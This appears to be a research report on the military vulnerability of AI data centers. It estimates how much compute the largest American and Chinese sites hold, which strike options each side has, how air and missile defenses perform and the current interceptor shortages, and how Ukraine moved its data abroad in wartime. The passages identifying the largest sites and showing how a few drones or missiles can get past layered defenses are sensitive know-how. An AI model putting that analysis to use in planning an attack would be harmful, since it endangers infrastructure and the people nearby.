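*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) gave an earlier estimate of about 75% for the United States and about 15% for China in March 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the American share at almost three-quarters in May 2025, but it cites the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

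China's share may not have fallen by a third since then, because the two estimates use different data. Pilz and colleagues added up the supercomputers they could find, which they thought made up 10% to 20% of the world total. Customs data cover far more chips but can miss smuggled ones.

### The American clusters

Northern Virginia is the main center of the American cloud industry. Cleanview, a commercial tracker, counts 852 data centers of all kinds in Virginia, including planned ones, compared with 808 in Texas and 300 in Pennsylvania.

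Large AI sites are more spread out. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them worldwide, including 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Developers tend to build where they can get electricity soonest. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that quick access to power matters more to their returns than energy prices or tax incentives.

The five largest sites are in Tennessee, Texas, Indiana, Ohio and Georgia. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1,246 MW, ahead of New Carlisle in Indiana.

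### How much do the largest sites hold?

The share at the largest sites depends on the national total, which nobody publishes directly. A rough estimate takes three steps:

1. At the end of 2025, the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation, according to Epoch AI.
2. Capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the total reached about 38 million by late November 2026.
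3. The American share, at 72%, is about 28 million.

| Largest American sites | Combined compute (H100 equivalents) | Share of American capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 million | 5% |
| Five | 4.9 million | 18% |
| Ten | 6.3–8.0 million | 23–29% |

The figure for ten sites is a range because the sizes of the seventh to tenth largest are guesses. The upper end assumes that all four are as large as the sixth, a Google site in Oklahoma with about 637,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The lower end uses four smaller American sites with available estimates.

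The national total could be much too high or too low. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. If all of that uncertainty is about the total, the five largest sites could hold from 12% to 30% of American capacity.

Concentration doesn't seem to have changed much in a year. Epoch AI estimated that in November 2025, 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's AI compute, or about 21% of the American total. That estimate counted all delivered chips, including those not yet in operation. On the same basis, the ten largest sites now hold 18% to 23%.

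These shares suggest that an attacker would have to destroy many sites to cripple American AI as a whole. At the current growth rate, the rest of the industry would make up the loss of the country's largest site in about three weeks, and the loss of all five in about two and a half months. But the company that used a destroyed site could lose most of its compute.

### What if the planned campuses open on time?

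The five largest planned campuses would have about 9.1 GW of computing hardware by 2028, according to Epoch AI, about twice as much as the five largest have today. Fairwater in Wisconsin would be the largest, followed by New Carlisle (1,925 MW), a Stargate site in New Mexico (1,750 MW), Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (1,632 MW) and Colossus 2 (1,531 MW).

Even so, their share of national capacity might not rise. If American compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 116 million H100 equivalents by mid-2028. The five campuses would then hold 9% of it with today's mix of chips. If they used only Nvidia's Rubin chips, which provide about twice as much compute per gigawatt, they would hold 18%, the same as now. The largest campus would hold at most about 4%.

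If national capacity only doubled each year, the five largest campuses' share would be between 13% and 26%. Delays at these campuses would reduce their share. Epoch AI leaves out projects that haven't started construction, so a giant one could still change the ranking.

### China's coast and western hubs

Demand for computing in China is greatest in and around the big eastern cities, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program to move some computing inland. It named eight national hubs, of which three serve the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and a fourth serves Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou.

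The eastern hubs handle work that needs a quick response, such as payments. The western ones are better suited to storage, backups and AI training, which can tolerate some delay. The program's official aims are economic, but it also puts some of China's compute farther from the sea.

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023. China's goal for 2025 was a national capacity of 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations per second. That figure is based on 32-bit arithmetic, while H100 equivalents are based on 8-bit, so it is a poor measure of China's share of AI compute.

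The best-documented large AI site in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the Inner Mongolian hub. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 MW of computing hardware, and projects that it will have 141,000 H100 equivalents and 351 MW by early 2028. It has about an eighteenth of Colossus 2's compute but a seventh of its power capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

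If China has 10% of the world's compute, or about 3.8 million H100 equivalents, Horinger holds only about 2% of the national total. Horinger, Huawei's campus at Wuhu in the east, and a new site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, together hold about 5%. China's compute may be more dispersed than America's, or outsiders may not have found its largest sites. Reliable figures for China's five and ten largest sites aren't available.

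The estimates for known sites are also uncertain. In November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, but it had revised its view of which chips the site uses. Satellite images can show how much cooling a building has, but not which chips are inside.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds. Smuggling makes the national total harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute at that time.

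An attack that destroyed 100,000 H100 equivalents would do more lasting harm in China than in the United States, because China would find it harder to replace them. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and American export controls limit what China can buy.

### What China could reach

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a contest in which each state builds up its own AI and tries to degrade its rival's, including by striking data centers. The model gives both sides the same options, but their actual options differ because the United States has bases, ships and allies near China, while China has no comparable presence near North America.

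The largest American AI sites are roughly 10,000 km or more from China. Nuclear missiles can cover that distance, but China's options for a conventional strike are limited:

- Missiles: The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military gives the DF-27 a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. That is enough to reach Alaska and Hawaii and perhaps the northwestern mainland. The 2023 edition said China might be exploring conventional missiles of intercontinental range, which could reach the whole country.
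- Submarines: China is building nuclear-powered submarines that could carry cruise missiles for use against land targets. They would have to cross the Pacific without American forces finding them, and most of the largest AI sites are hundreds of kilometers inland.
- Bombers: In July 2024, Chinese and Russian bombers flew together near Alaska. China's current bombers are versions of a 1950s Soviet design and would need refueling or a foreign base to threaten the mainland. A longer-range stealth bomber is in development.

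On this evidence, China might manage a few conventional strikes on the American mainland, but probably not a long campaign against inland data centers. Russia has more experience with long-range conventional weapons. Commanders responsible for defending North America have warned Congress for years that Russian bombers and submarines could attack the continent with conventional cruise missiles.

### What the United States could reach

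American forces have more ways to strike China. The Navy can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range of about 1,600 km, from destroyers and submarines, and the Army has placed a launcher for them in the Philippines. In June 2025, American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back to bomb nuclear sites, which shows the Air Force can strike another continent without a base nearby.

But China's air defenses are much stronger than Iran's were. *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham et al., RAND Corporation, 2015) found that Chinese improvements had already made it harder for American aircraft to operate in Chinese airspace. China can also attack the bases and ships that American forces would use. Allies such as Japan might refuse to let the United States launch attacks on the mainland from their territory.

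Distance gives the western hubs some protection. Shanghai is about 800 km from the American bases on Okinawa, while the hubs in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou are at least 2,000 km away. An aircraft or cruise missile would have to fly much farther over defended territory to reach them.

An attacker would also have other targets for its long-range weapons. In war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2023, the United States typically used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. A commander short of long-range weapons would probably use them on ships, air bases and missile launchers before AI training sites, unless the attack was meant to stop an AI project.

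### Why a conventional missile can look nuclear

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then track the missile, but neither can show what kind of warhead it carries. Some Chinese missiles, including the DF-26 and probably the DF-27, have both nuclear and conventional versions. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to respond before it hit.

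In the 2000s the Pentagon wanted to put conventional warheads on some of its submarine-launched Trident missiles. Congress refused to fund the plan, largely because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

A missile fired at a data center could also be mistaken, for much of its flight, for one fired at nuclear forces if the two are in the same region. China has built nuclear missile silos in Xinjiang, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, and the last two also have computing hubs. Nebraska has four of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, along with nuclear silos and the headquarters of the command that controls American nuclear forces.

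Leaders could infer something about the attacker's aim from the number of missiles. Destroying a country's nuclear weapons would take hundreds of warheads, so one or two missiles would make little sense as the start of such an attack. But a single warhead could be meant to kill the country's leaders or produce an electromagnetic pulse.

Recent wars suggest that nuclear powers don't automatically respond to conventional strikes with nuclear weapons. India hit Pakistani air bases with missiles in May 2025, and Ukraine has repeatedly struck Russian territory. But neither involved long-range ballistic missiles fired between the United States and China, so the evidence that such an exchange would stay conventional is weak.

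An attacker could warn its enemy before launching, as Russia notified the United States before firing a new missile at Ukraine in November 2024. The warning might reduce the danger that the enemy would misread the launch, but it would also give the enemy time to prepare, and the enemy might not believe it. Cruise missiles and bombers leave more time for a decision, although some of each can carry nuclear weapons.

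### Drones launched from inside the country

An attacker can hit distant targets without long-range missiles if it brings weapons into the target country beforehand. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near four Russian air bases. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. Less than two weeks later, Israeli agents used drones inside Iran to attack missile launchers and air defenses.

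The Ukrainian operation shows that distance offers little protection from this kind of attack. But Ukraine needed about 18 months to prepare it and had to keep it secret throughout. After a first attack, the target country would probably search trucks and tighten its borders, so a second would be much harder. This method therefore seems better suited to a surprise attack at the start of a war than to keeping a data center out of action for years.

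Small drones would also be less likely to destroy most of the chips at a gigawatt campus than to destroy bombers at an air base. The Russian bombers stood in the open, many with fuel in their tanks, so a small explosive could destroy one. The chips at a campus are indoors and spread over several buildings, though small drones could still interrupt the work and damage some equipment.

The United States may be more exposed to such an attack than China, because it has more open borders and fewer controls on movement. It has also had trouble identifying drones near its bases. Drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 days in December 2023, and officials did not publicly identify the operators. China requires drone owners to register under their real names and watches its population closely, but Russia had strict security too.

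### Compute at home and abroad

If the rest of the world has 18% of AI compute, it has about 7 million H100 equivalents, nearly twice as much as China. Much of it belongs to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that such companies often build outside the United States. The amount abroad may grow, since American developers face limits on grid capacity and permits while Gulf states are offering energy and capital.

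Compute abroad is usually within reach of more enemies than compute at home. Iran's longest-range missiles can travel about 2,000 km, which is far enough to reach the UAE campus under construction in the Gulf but not the American mainland. Many of the missiles that China built to attack air bases can reach sites in Japan and South Korea.

An attacker may also expect a weaker response to a strike on a foreign site. A Chinese missile strike on a data center in Texas would be an attack on American soil, whereas Washington would have more freedom to limit its response if the target were an American company's data center in a third country. The host government might want to stay out of the war, though the attack could also turn a neutral country into an enemy.

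American and Chinese interests overlap in some places. Malaysia has one of the largest AI data centers outside the United States, a 473 MW site in Johor. American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in other countries, according to Epoch AI. An attacker would therefore need to know whose work was running at a foreign site, and could destroy compute that its own companies were using.

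The United States has an easier way than force to cut Chinese developers off from foreign compute. It could forbid companies that use American chips from serving Chinese developers, and threaten to withhold new chips from any company that refused. China has less control over the supply of advanced chips, so it has fewer ways to cut off American developers without using force.

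## Can air and missile defense protect a fixed site?

Air defense can stop most drones an enemy sends at a data center, but a few will usually get through in a large attack. Ballistic missiles are harder to stop, and by late 2026 the interceptors that can stop them were scarce.

### The layers

Air defenses normally combine several kinds of weapons, so a drone that gets past one must still get past the next. Sensors have to find the drone first. Radar can detect a high-flying missile from far away, but hills and the curve of the Earth hide low-flying drones until they are close. Defenders therefore add cameras and receivers that pick up a drone's radio signals.

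CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, and CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* describe what most of the weapons can do:

| Layer | What it can stop | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drones that need a radio link or satellite navigation | Little effect on drones that steer themselves |
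| Guns | Drones and some cruise missiles | Short range, and the shells fall on whatever is below |
| Interceptor drones and guided rockets | Slow drones | Difficulty catching jet-powered drones |
| Short-range and air-to-air missiles | Drones, cruise missiles and aircraft | About $450,000 to $1 million a shot |
| Patriot | Aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles near the end of their flight | Scarce, and covers a small area against ballistic missiles |
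| THAAD and the Navy's SM-3 | Ballistic missiles at high altitude | Very scarce, and no use against drones |

The layers of defense a campus needs depend on who might attack it. Guns and interceptor drones could be enough for a site that faces only a few drones launched from a truck. Microwave weapons may become another short-range option. A campus in the Gulf, which is within range of Iran's ballistic missiles, also needs Patriot or a similar system.

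### Ballistic and hypersonic missiles

A propeller-driven attack drone flies at about 180 km/h, so it takes ten minutes to cover 30 km, which gives the air defense crew time to fire again if the first shot misses. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes, coasts along a high arc and comes down at two kilometers a second or more. It covers the last 30 km in 15 seconds or less.

The newest Patriot interceptors ram the incoming missile instead of exploding near it, because a damaged missile can keep falling with its warhead intact. A near miss might push the warhead far enough off course to save a small target, but is less likely to save a campus almost two kilometers across.

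"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound. Many ballistic missiles are that fast, but the word usually refers to weapons that can also maneuver at that speed. Soon after an ordinary ballistic missile is launched, defenders can calculate where it is going. A glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and glides through the upper atmosphere, can change course, and it flies too low for interceptors like the SM-3 that work in space.

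*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, claims that "above-ground datacenters cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles." It gives no evidence for this claim, which is too strong if taken literally. In May 2023 Ukraine said that a Patriot battery had shot down a Russian Kinzhal, which Russia calls hypersonic, and the Pentagon confirmed the shootdown. But the Kinzhal is essentially an air-launched ballistic missile, and it maneuvers less than a hypersonic glide vehicle. No country is publicly known to have shot down a glide vehicle in combat. The United States and Japan are developing an interceptor for glide vehicles, but it probably won't be ready until the 2030s.

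The claim is more plausible if the enemy fires several missiles. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a hypersonic missile. If interceptors fail independently, the chance of stopping all four missiles in a small attack is only 6% with one interceptor per missile and 32% with two. Unless interceptors are much better than this, a state with plenty of hypersonic missiles could probably hit any campus within range.

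China has few conventional missiles that can reach the American mainland, so the claim is more relevant to data centers in East Asia, Europe and the Gulf than to those in Texas or Ohio. A single conventional warhead would also leave many of the chips on a large campus intact.

### Twenty drones

If a defense stops each drone with probability *p*, and one drone's fate doesn't affect another's, the chance of stopping all *n* drones is

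*p*<sup>*n*</sup>,

and the average number that get through is *n*(1 − *p*).

If 20 drones attack a site and the defense has a 90% chance of stopping each one, two get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 is 12%. If the chance of stopping each drone is 95%, one gets through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 is 36%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 20, the defense would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each one.

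This is the main argument for several layers of defense. If two layers each stop 90% of the drones that reach them, only 1% get past both, and the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 82%.

In practice, failures are not independent:

- Several launchers often rely on one radar. The United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD, and Small Wars Journal points out that the interceptors are useless without them.
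- Launchers run out. A THAAD battery has 48 interceptors, so if its crew fires two at each missile, it can engage 24 missiles before it has to reload.
- One weakness can affect every drone of the same type. Some new drones don't transmit control signals, Stokel-Walker notes, so a defense that depends on detecting or jamming those signals would miss all of them.
- Bad weather and tired crews make every shot less likely to succeed.

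Suppose 20 drones attack a site. On nine nights out of ten, the defense has a 95% chance of stopping each one, but on the tenth the radar fails and the chance falls to 45%. On average, two drones get through, the same as if the chance were 90% every night. Compared with that constant 90%, the chance that none gets through rises from 12% to 32%, but the chance that eight or more get through rises from 0.04% to about 9%.

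For a data center, the second change probably matters more. Spare transformers and cooling units can replace what one or two hits destroy, but eight hits could destroy the spares as well.

### How good are the published interception rates?

Most interception rates come from the governments doing the intercepting, which have reasons to make their defenses look good. The rates are also hard to compare because governments calculate them differently.

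By the evening of March 2, 2026, the UAE had intercepted 645 of 689 Iranian drones, or 94%, according to Defense Ministry figures in Aletihad's *UAE’s air defences successfully intercept 9 ballistic missiles, 6 cruise missiles* (2026). Some of the other 44 had already damaged two Amazon data centers. About a week later, the ministry's total was 1,359 of 1,440 drones, also 94%, Defence Leaders reports. At that rate, the chance of intercepting every drone in an attack of 20 is about 30%.

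For ballistic missiles, the interception rate depends on whether those that fell in the sea are counted. The ministry said it had detected 262 by March 10, of which two hit land, 19 fell in the sea and air defenses intercepted the rest. The rate is 92% of all the missiles, or 99% if those that fell in the sea are excluded because they didn't need to be intercepted. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) puts the rate at 95%. It also reports that after March 10 the ministry gave only the number of missiles it had "engaged", not the number it had intercepted. By April 7 it had engaged 520 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,221 drones, according to *UAE air defence systems successfully intercept one ballistic missile, 11 UAVs* (Aletihad, 2026).

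The UAE's interception rates are plausible, since independent analysts also think the defense of the Gulf went well. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes the interception rates as high but not perfect, and reports that the attacks that got through extensively damaged bases. Those bases were presumably better protected than Amazon's data centers.

Israel had one of the world's densest missile defenses when it fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025. Its defense ministry claimed to have stopped about 86% of Iran's ballistic missiles, with American help. One that got through damaged the power station at the Haifa oil refinery, and the operator had to shut down the whole refinery. Damage to a data center's power supply could shut it down too. American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s in those 12 days, according to CSIS.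 At the current production rate of 96 a year, replacing the THAAD interceptors would take over a year and a half.

Ukraine's interception rates are much lower. *Ukraine's Air Defense Disadvantage* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, reports that Ukraine stops about half of Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly about twice as fast as its other attack drones. In July 2026, Ukraine stopped only about 15% of Russian ballistic missiles. These figures presumably come from the Ukrainian military, which has less reason to exaggerate its success because it wants more interceptors.

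The 15% reflects Ukraine's shortage of interceptors as well as Patriot's accuracy, because crews have to decide which missiles are worth shooting at. Russia can fire up to 350 ballistic missiles a month, while President Zelensky says Ukraine receives about 12 Patriot interceptors a month. Even if each one destroyed a missile, 12 interceptors would stop only about 3% of 350 missiles.

None of these national rates indicates how well a particular site would be protected, because a government can have a good average by defending its capital and air bases well and leaving other places almost undefended.

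### What a shot costs

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the weapon cost the attacker. CSIS gives a price of $35,000 for LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, which is a reasonable guide to what such drones cost. Against a drone at that price, one shot gives these ratios:

| Interceptor | Price | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 13 |
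| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 29 |
| Patriot | $3–4 million | 86–114 |

The Patriot price comes from Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. If the crew fires two interceptors at each drone, the ratios double.

Defenders do not usually spend around 100 times a drone's price to shoot it down. CSIS found that American forces almost never used Patriots against cheap drones, though Gulf states may have done so in the first days of the war. Defenders more often used helicopters and planes armed with guns or air-to-air missiles. Interceptor drones can cost less than the drones they destroy, since Ukraine's reportedly cost only a few thousand dollars each.

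An interceptor is worth firing if its chance of success, multiplied by the damage it would prevent, is greater than its price, even if it costs far more than the drone it destroys. For a $4 million Patriot with a 90% chance of success, the damage has to be more than about $4.4 million, which is less than half the price of one AI rack by Foxconn's estimate. Even very expensive interceptors can therefore be worth using to defend a $30 billion campus.

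But the defender may run out of interceptors long before it runs out of money. The UAE engaged 2,221 drones in less than six weeks. Firing two Patriot interceptors at each would have cost $13 billion to $18 billion, which is still less than the price of the campus, but it would have used 4,442 interceptors. Manufacturers make about 600 of the current model a year, so replacing them would take more than seven years.

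### The interceptor shortage

In July 2026, CSIS estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock (Stars and Stripes, 2026). It estimated that 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors remained, compared with 452 before the war. The real numbers are classified, so CSIS bases its estimates on budget documents and reports of how many missiles American forces have fired.

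Officials familiar with the stocks gave The New York Times a higher figure. They said the military had used more than 1,500 Patriots and had fewer than 1,700 left, according to a December summary by the Egyptian outlet El Balad. CSIS leaves out some older Patriots, but it thinks there are at most 400 of those, so they explain only part of the difference.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told CBS News that claims of a shortage were false. But CBS News also reports that General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned in an internal planning document in December 2025, before the war with Iran, that stocks of both interceptors would stay too low until 2030. Because the document was internal, his warning was probably not an attempt to embarrass the government.

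Europe is short of Patriot missiles too. PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026) cites an American defense official and a NATO official on the shortage. Interfax's *Bloomberg сообщил о сокращении запасов ЗРК Patriot в Европе до минимума* reports that Bloomberg's sources said in November that European armies were often unwilling to give Ukraine their Patriots without a firm promise of replacements.

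More money will increase the supply of interceptors only slowly. The Pentagon signed contracts in June and July worth up to $94 billion for Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Lockheed Martin, which makes both, plans to raise annual production of Patriots to 2,000 by 2030 and of THAAD interceptors from 96 to 400. The supply of solid rocket motors is the biggest constraint, according to Gulf News. About half of the Patriots go to other countries, and a new order takes an average of three and a half years to complete. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimated in May that stocks of both interceptors would need at least three years to return to their prewar levels, and American forces have fired more since then.

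An AI company therefore can't count on getting Patriot protection for a campus that opens in the next few years, even if it offers to pay. Cheap defenses against drones are more realistic because factories can make them much faster.

### Who may defend a private data center?

In most countries the owner of a data center may watch for drones but not attack them. Stokel-Walker writes that aviation law generally forbids jamming or shooting down a drone without official permission. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a federal crime. It also bars private companies from using jammers. Congress has given a few federal departments the power to stop drones. In December 2025 it extended some of this power to trained state and local police, but not to companies.

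These rules exist for good reasons, since a jammer can interfere with phones and aircraft navigation, and a drone that a guard shoots down could land on a house. But under them, a company could detect an attack and have no legal way to stop it. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* points out that local police would probably respond first and may not have the training or equipment. Police would have little chance against a military attack.

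In August 2026 the San Francisco startup Impact Drones announced a project to build autonomous interceptor drones to protect data centers, airports and power grids, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). American customers would presumably need government permission to use them.

Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the state broadcaster Vesti in October that Russia had only just relaxed its ban on private air defense. He said that companies had no specialists who could run it. Private air defenses also need a direct line to the military, so that guards don't fire at friendly aircraft.

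An owner can do more with passive measures, which protect a site without shooting at anything. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, told Stokel-Walker that operators can build screens around generators and ventilation units and hang nets to make the site harder to see from the air. Operators can also space generators and cooling units far enough apart that one explosion doesn't damage two of them. Russia's digital ministry recommended reinforced buildings, nets and jamming in October, and The Insider reports that operators had already begun to install nets. An investment director estimated that such measures would add 5% to 10% to the cost of a site, according to Vesti. The measures should reduce damage from fragments and small drones, but the owner of MiroHost doubts that anything except building deep underground would protect a data center from a direct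 hit. Russia recommends bunkers for its most important sites, and the UAE is considering underground halls. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long, which would mean four and a half to 15 years instead of the usual 18 to 36 months.

### Where data centers rank

Governments have few good air defenses and must choose which sites to protect. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* reports that data centers rank below oil refineries and desalination plants for protection. That order makes sense in the Gulf, where cities get much of their drinking water from desalination and could run out within days. Air bases also come before data centers, because the aircraft there help defend everything else.

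Russia has made its ranking explicit. Kommersant reports that the digital ministry divides important data centers into three classes:

- K1: an attack could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more.
- K2: an attack could disrupt important regional or industrial systems for at least four hours.
- K3: an attack would seriously hurt individual companies or other organizations, but not the country as a whole.

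By these criteria, a campus that only trains commercial AI models would probably be in the lowest class, however much it cost. Russia's digital minister has talked to the Defense Ministry about military protection for data centers, according to Life.ru.

Some American experts want their government to give data centers a higher priority. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that technology companies have no armies or air defenses, and recommends that Washington treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the United States. CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list* argues for officially recognizing data centers as critical infrastructure. Such recognition might improve planning and intelligence sharing, but it wouldn't add interceptors.

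Two researchers at the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect the largest campuses to become national assets that need defending. They also think that being deep inside a large country protects a site from all but the most aggressive attacks. That location is probably the best protection American campuses have for now. The US Army has only eight THAAD batteries, and covering the five largest American AI sites, which are in five different states, could take five of them. Those batteries would be unavailable for Guam, South Korea or the Gulf.

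### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States, including interceptors in space. In May 2025 he estimated its cost at $175 billion and said it would be working by the end of his term in January 2029. Many experts doubt both the cost and the date. The system was still in development in late 2026.

If Golden Dome works, it could protect data centers along with everything else in the United States, because a shield against long-range missiles covers large areas. It is also supposed to stop hypersonic missiles, and doing so would weaken the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But it would not protect American companies' campuses in the Gulf or Malaysia, and it would be little help against small drones launched from a truck a few kilometers away.

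The Pentagon doesn't seem to have singled out data centers for protection in its plan for Golden Dome. Defense.info describes Golden Dome as a system designed to keep working after it takes damage, and argues that the Pentagon should apply the same principle to AI data centers but hasn't yet.

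## Can data and computing be moved abroad in wartime?

A government or company can copy its data abroad in days or weeks, as Ukraine did in 2022. An AI developer could copy its models just as quickly, but it would then need somewhere to run them. Few countries have enough spare chips and power to replace a large data center campus.

### How Ukraine changed its law

Ukraine tightened its rules on keeping data inside the country shortly before the invasion. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2022) reports that a new storage requirement took effect on December 15, 2021. Parliament voted the next day to correct it, but a month later the speaker still hadn't signed the change.

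Accounts of the war usually credit a law that Ukraine's parliament passed a week before Russia's full-scale invasion with allowing data to be moved abroad. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022) credits this law, as does Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister at the time, in dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*.

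The text of that law, the Law on Cloud Services of February 17, 2022, doesn't support this version. Article 11 forbids public bodies from processing state secrets or state registers in data centers abroad. The law also didn't take effect until September 16, according to a later ministry document. It did delete a sentence from the personal data law, probably the December requirement, and that may have caused the confusion.

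After the invasion, on March 12, the Ukrainian government let state and local bodies put their systems in foreign clouds, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. Three days later parliament passed a wartime law that allows registers and backups to be kept abroad until six months after martial law ends. Agencies may also store encrypted copies in Ukrainian embassies. They may not put copies in Russia, in occupied territory or in countries that belong to a military or customs union with Russia, such as Belarus.

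Under the wartime law, agencies have to bring their systems home within those six months. But in February 2025 the government adopted a resolution that lets agencies leave data abroad after the war, dev.ua reports. A government resolution can't normally override an act of parliament, so parliament may still have to change the law.

### How the data left

On February 24, the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell of AWS had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London. They listed the most important records, including the population register and records of land ownership, taxes and education. By Saturday morning AWS had flown a set of Snowballs, rugged storage units about the size of a suitcase, to Kraków in Poland. Ukrainian officials drove them across the border that night.

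The first delivery contained three Snowballs, according to the technology news site The Stack, and each holds up to 80 terabytes. The Los Angeles Times article *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) reports that Ukraine sent much of the data over secure networks and that the loaded units went back to Amazon. Maxwell wouldn't tell The Stack whether anyone had carried them out of the country.

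Amazon says it had received more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data by the fourth month of the war, from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. That would fill 125 Snowballs, so it makes sense that networks carried much of it. It's not clear whether any register data left before the government's March 12 order, two weeks after the devices arrived.

Ukraine's state-owned PrivatBank, which serves about 40% of the population, made the best-documented move. It copied its systems to AWS after the central bank approved. It had also considered trucking its servers to another part of Ukraine or abroad, but that would have meant a long outage. According to AWS's *PrivatBank Protects Business, Safeguards Customer Access to Banking Services*, the bank moved 4 petabytes of client data and 270 applications from 3,500 servers in two months.

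According to a later AWS case study, the bank moved its main data center in less than 43 days, but the second took another six months. The bank completed the whole move by June 2023. When the work began, fewer than ten of its IT staff knew how to build on AWS.

Most of the 43 days presumably went into making hundreds of applications work on unfamiliar infrastructure while customers were still using them. Copying the data was probably faster. Sending 4 petabytes in 43 days takes an average of about 8.6 gigabits per second, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link could do it in less than four days.

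### Who tells the story

Nearly all the details of these moves come from Amazon, PrivatBank and the Ukrainian government, and each has a reason to present them as a success. Amazon had spent about $75 million on its Ukrainian effort by December 2022, the Los Angeles Times reports. In return it got publicity, a large bank as a customer and inquiries from other governments about similar backups. Fedorov said Amazon had "saved" the Ukrainian government and economy, but he was speaking at Amazon's conference in Las Vegas, where he was signing a cooperation agreement with the company.

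The main facts still seem reliable because several of them, such as the move of a bank with nearly 20 million customers, would be hard to invent. The larger claims deserve more caution. Maxwell told the Los Angeles Times, "You can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile," but a little over three years later Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers. Ukraine's copies are safer than its servers in Kyiv because they are in countries Russia hasn't attacked. A cloud region within Russia's reach would offer much less protection.

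### What is abroad now

By February 2025, Ukraine had moved more than 100 state registers and other information systems to the cloud, according to Fedorov. Infobae reports that AWS holds over 15 petabytes of data for more than 60 Ukrainian government bodies, although it counts DTEK, a private energy company, among them. The figure may also be old, since the Belgian trade publication Computable gave the same total in an article that apparently dates from late 2023.

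Many Ukrainian public bodies still don't have a backup in any cloud. In a December 2025 survey of public-sector cloud users by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, 39% said they used the cloud for backups and archives, and only 35% kept registers and databases there. The most common obstacles were money and a shortage of staff, according to the ministry's draft strategy, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*.

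### The test of September 2026

Russian strikes on Kyiv's data centers tested these preparations. The Kyiv Independent reports that MiroHost lost its Kyiv site on September 23, but that its founder, Oleksandr Olshansky, said 90% to 95% of its customers used infrastructure outside Ukraine and noticed nothing. Delo.ua's *Под землей, в облаке и за границей* (2026) reports that the company couldn't give even a rough date for restoring service to the rest.

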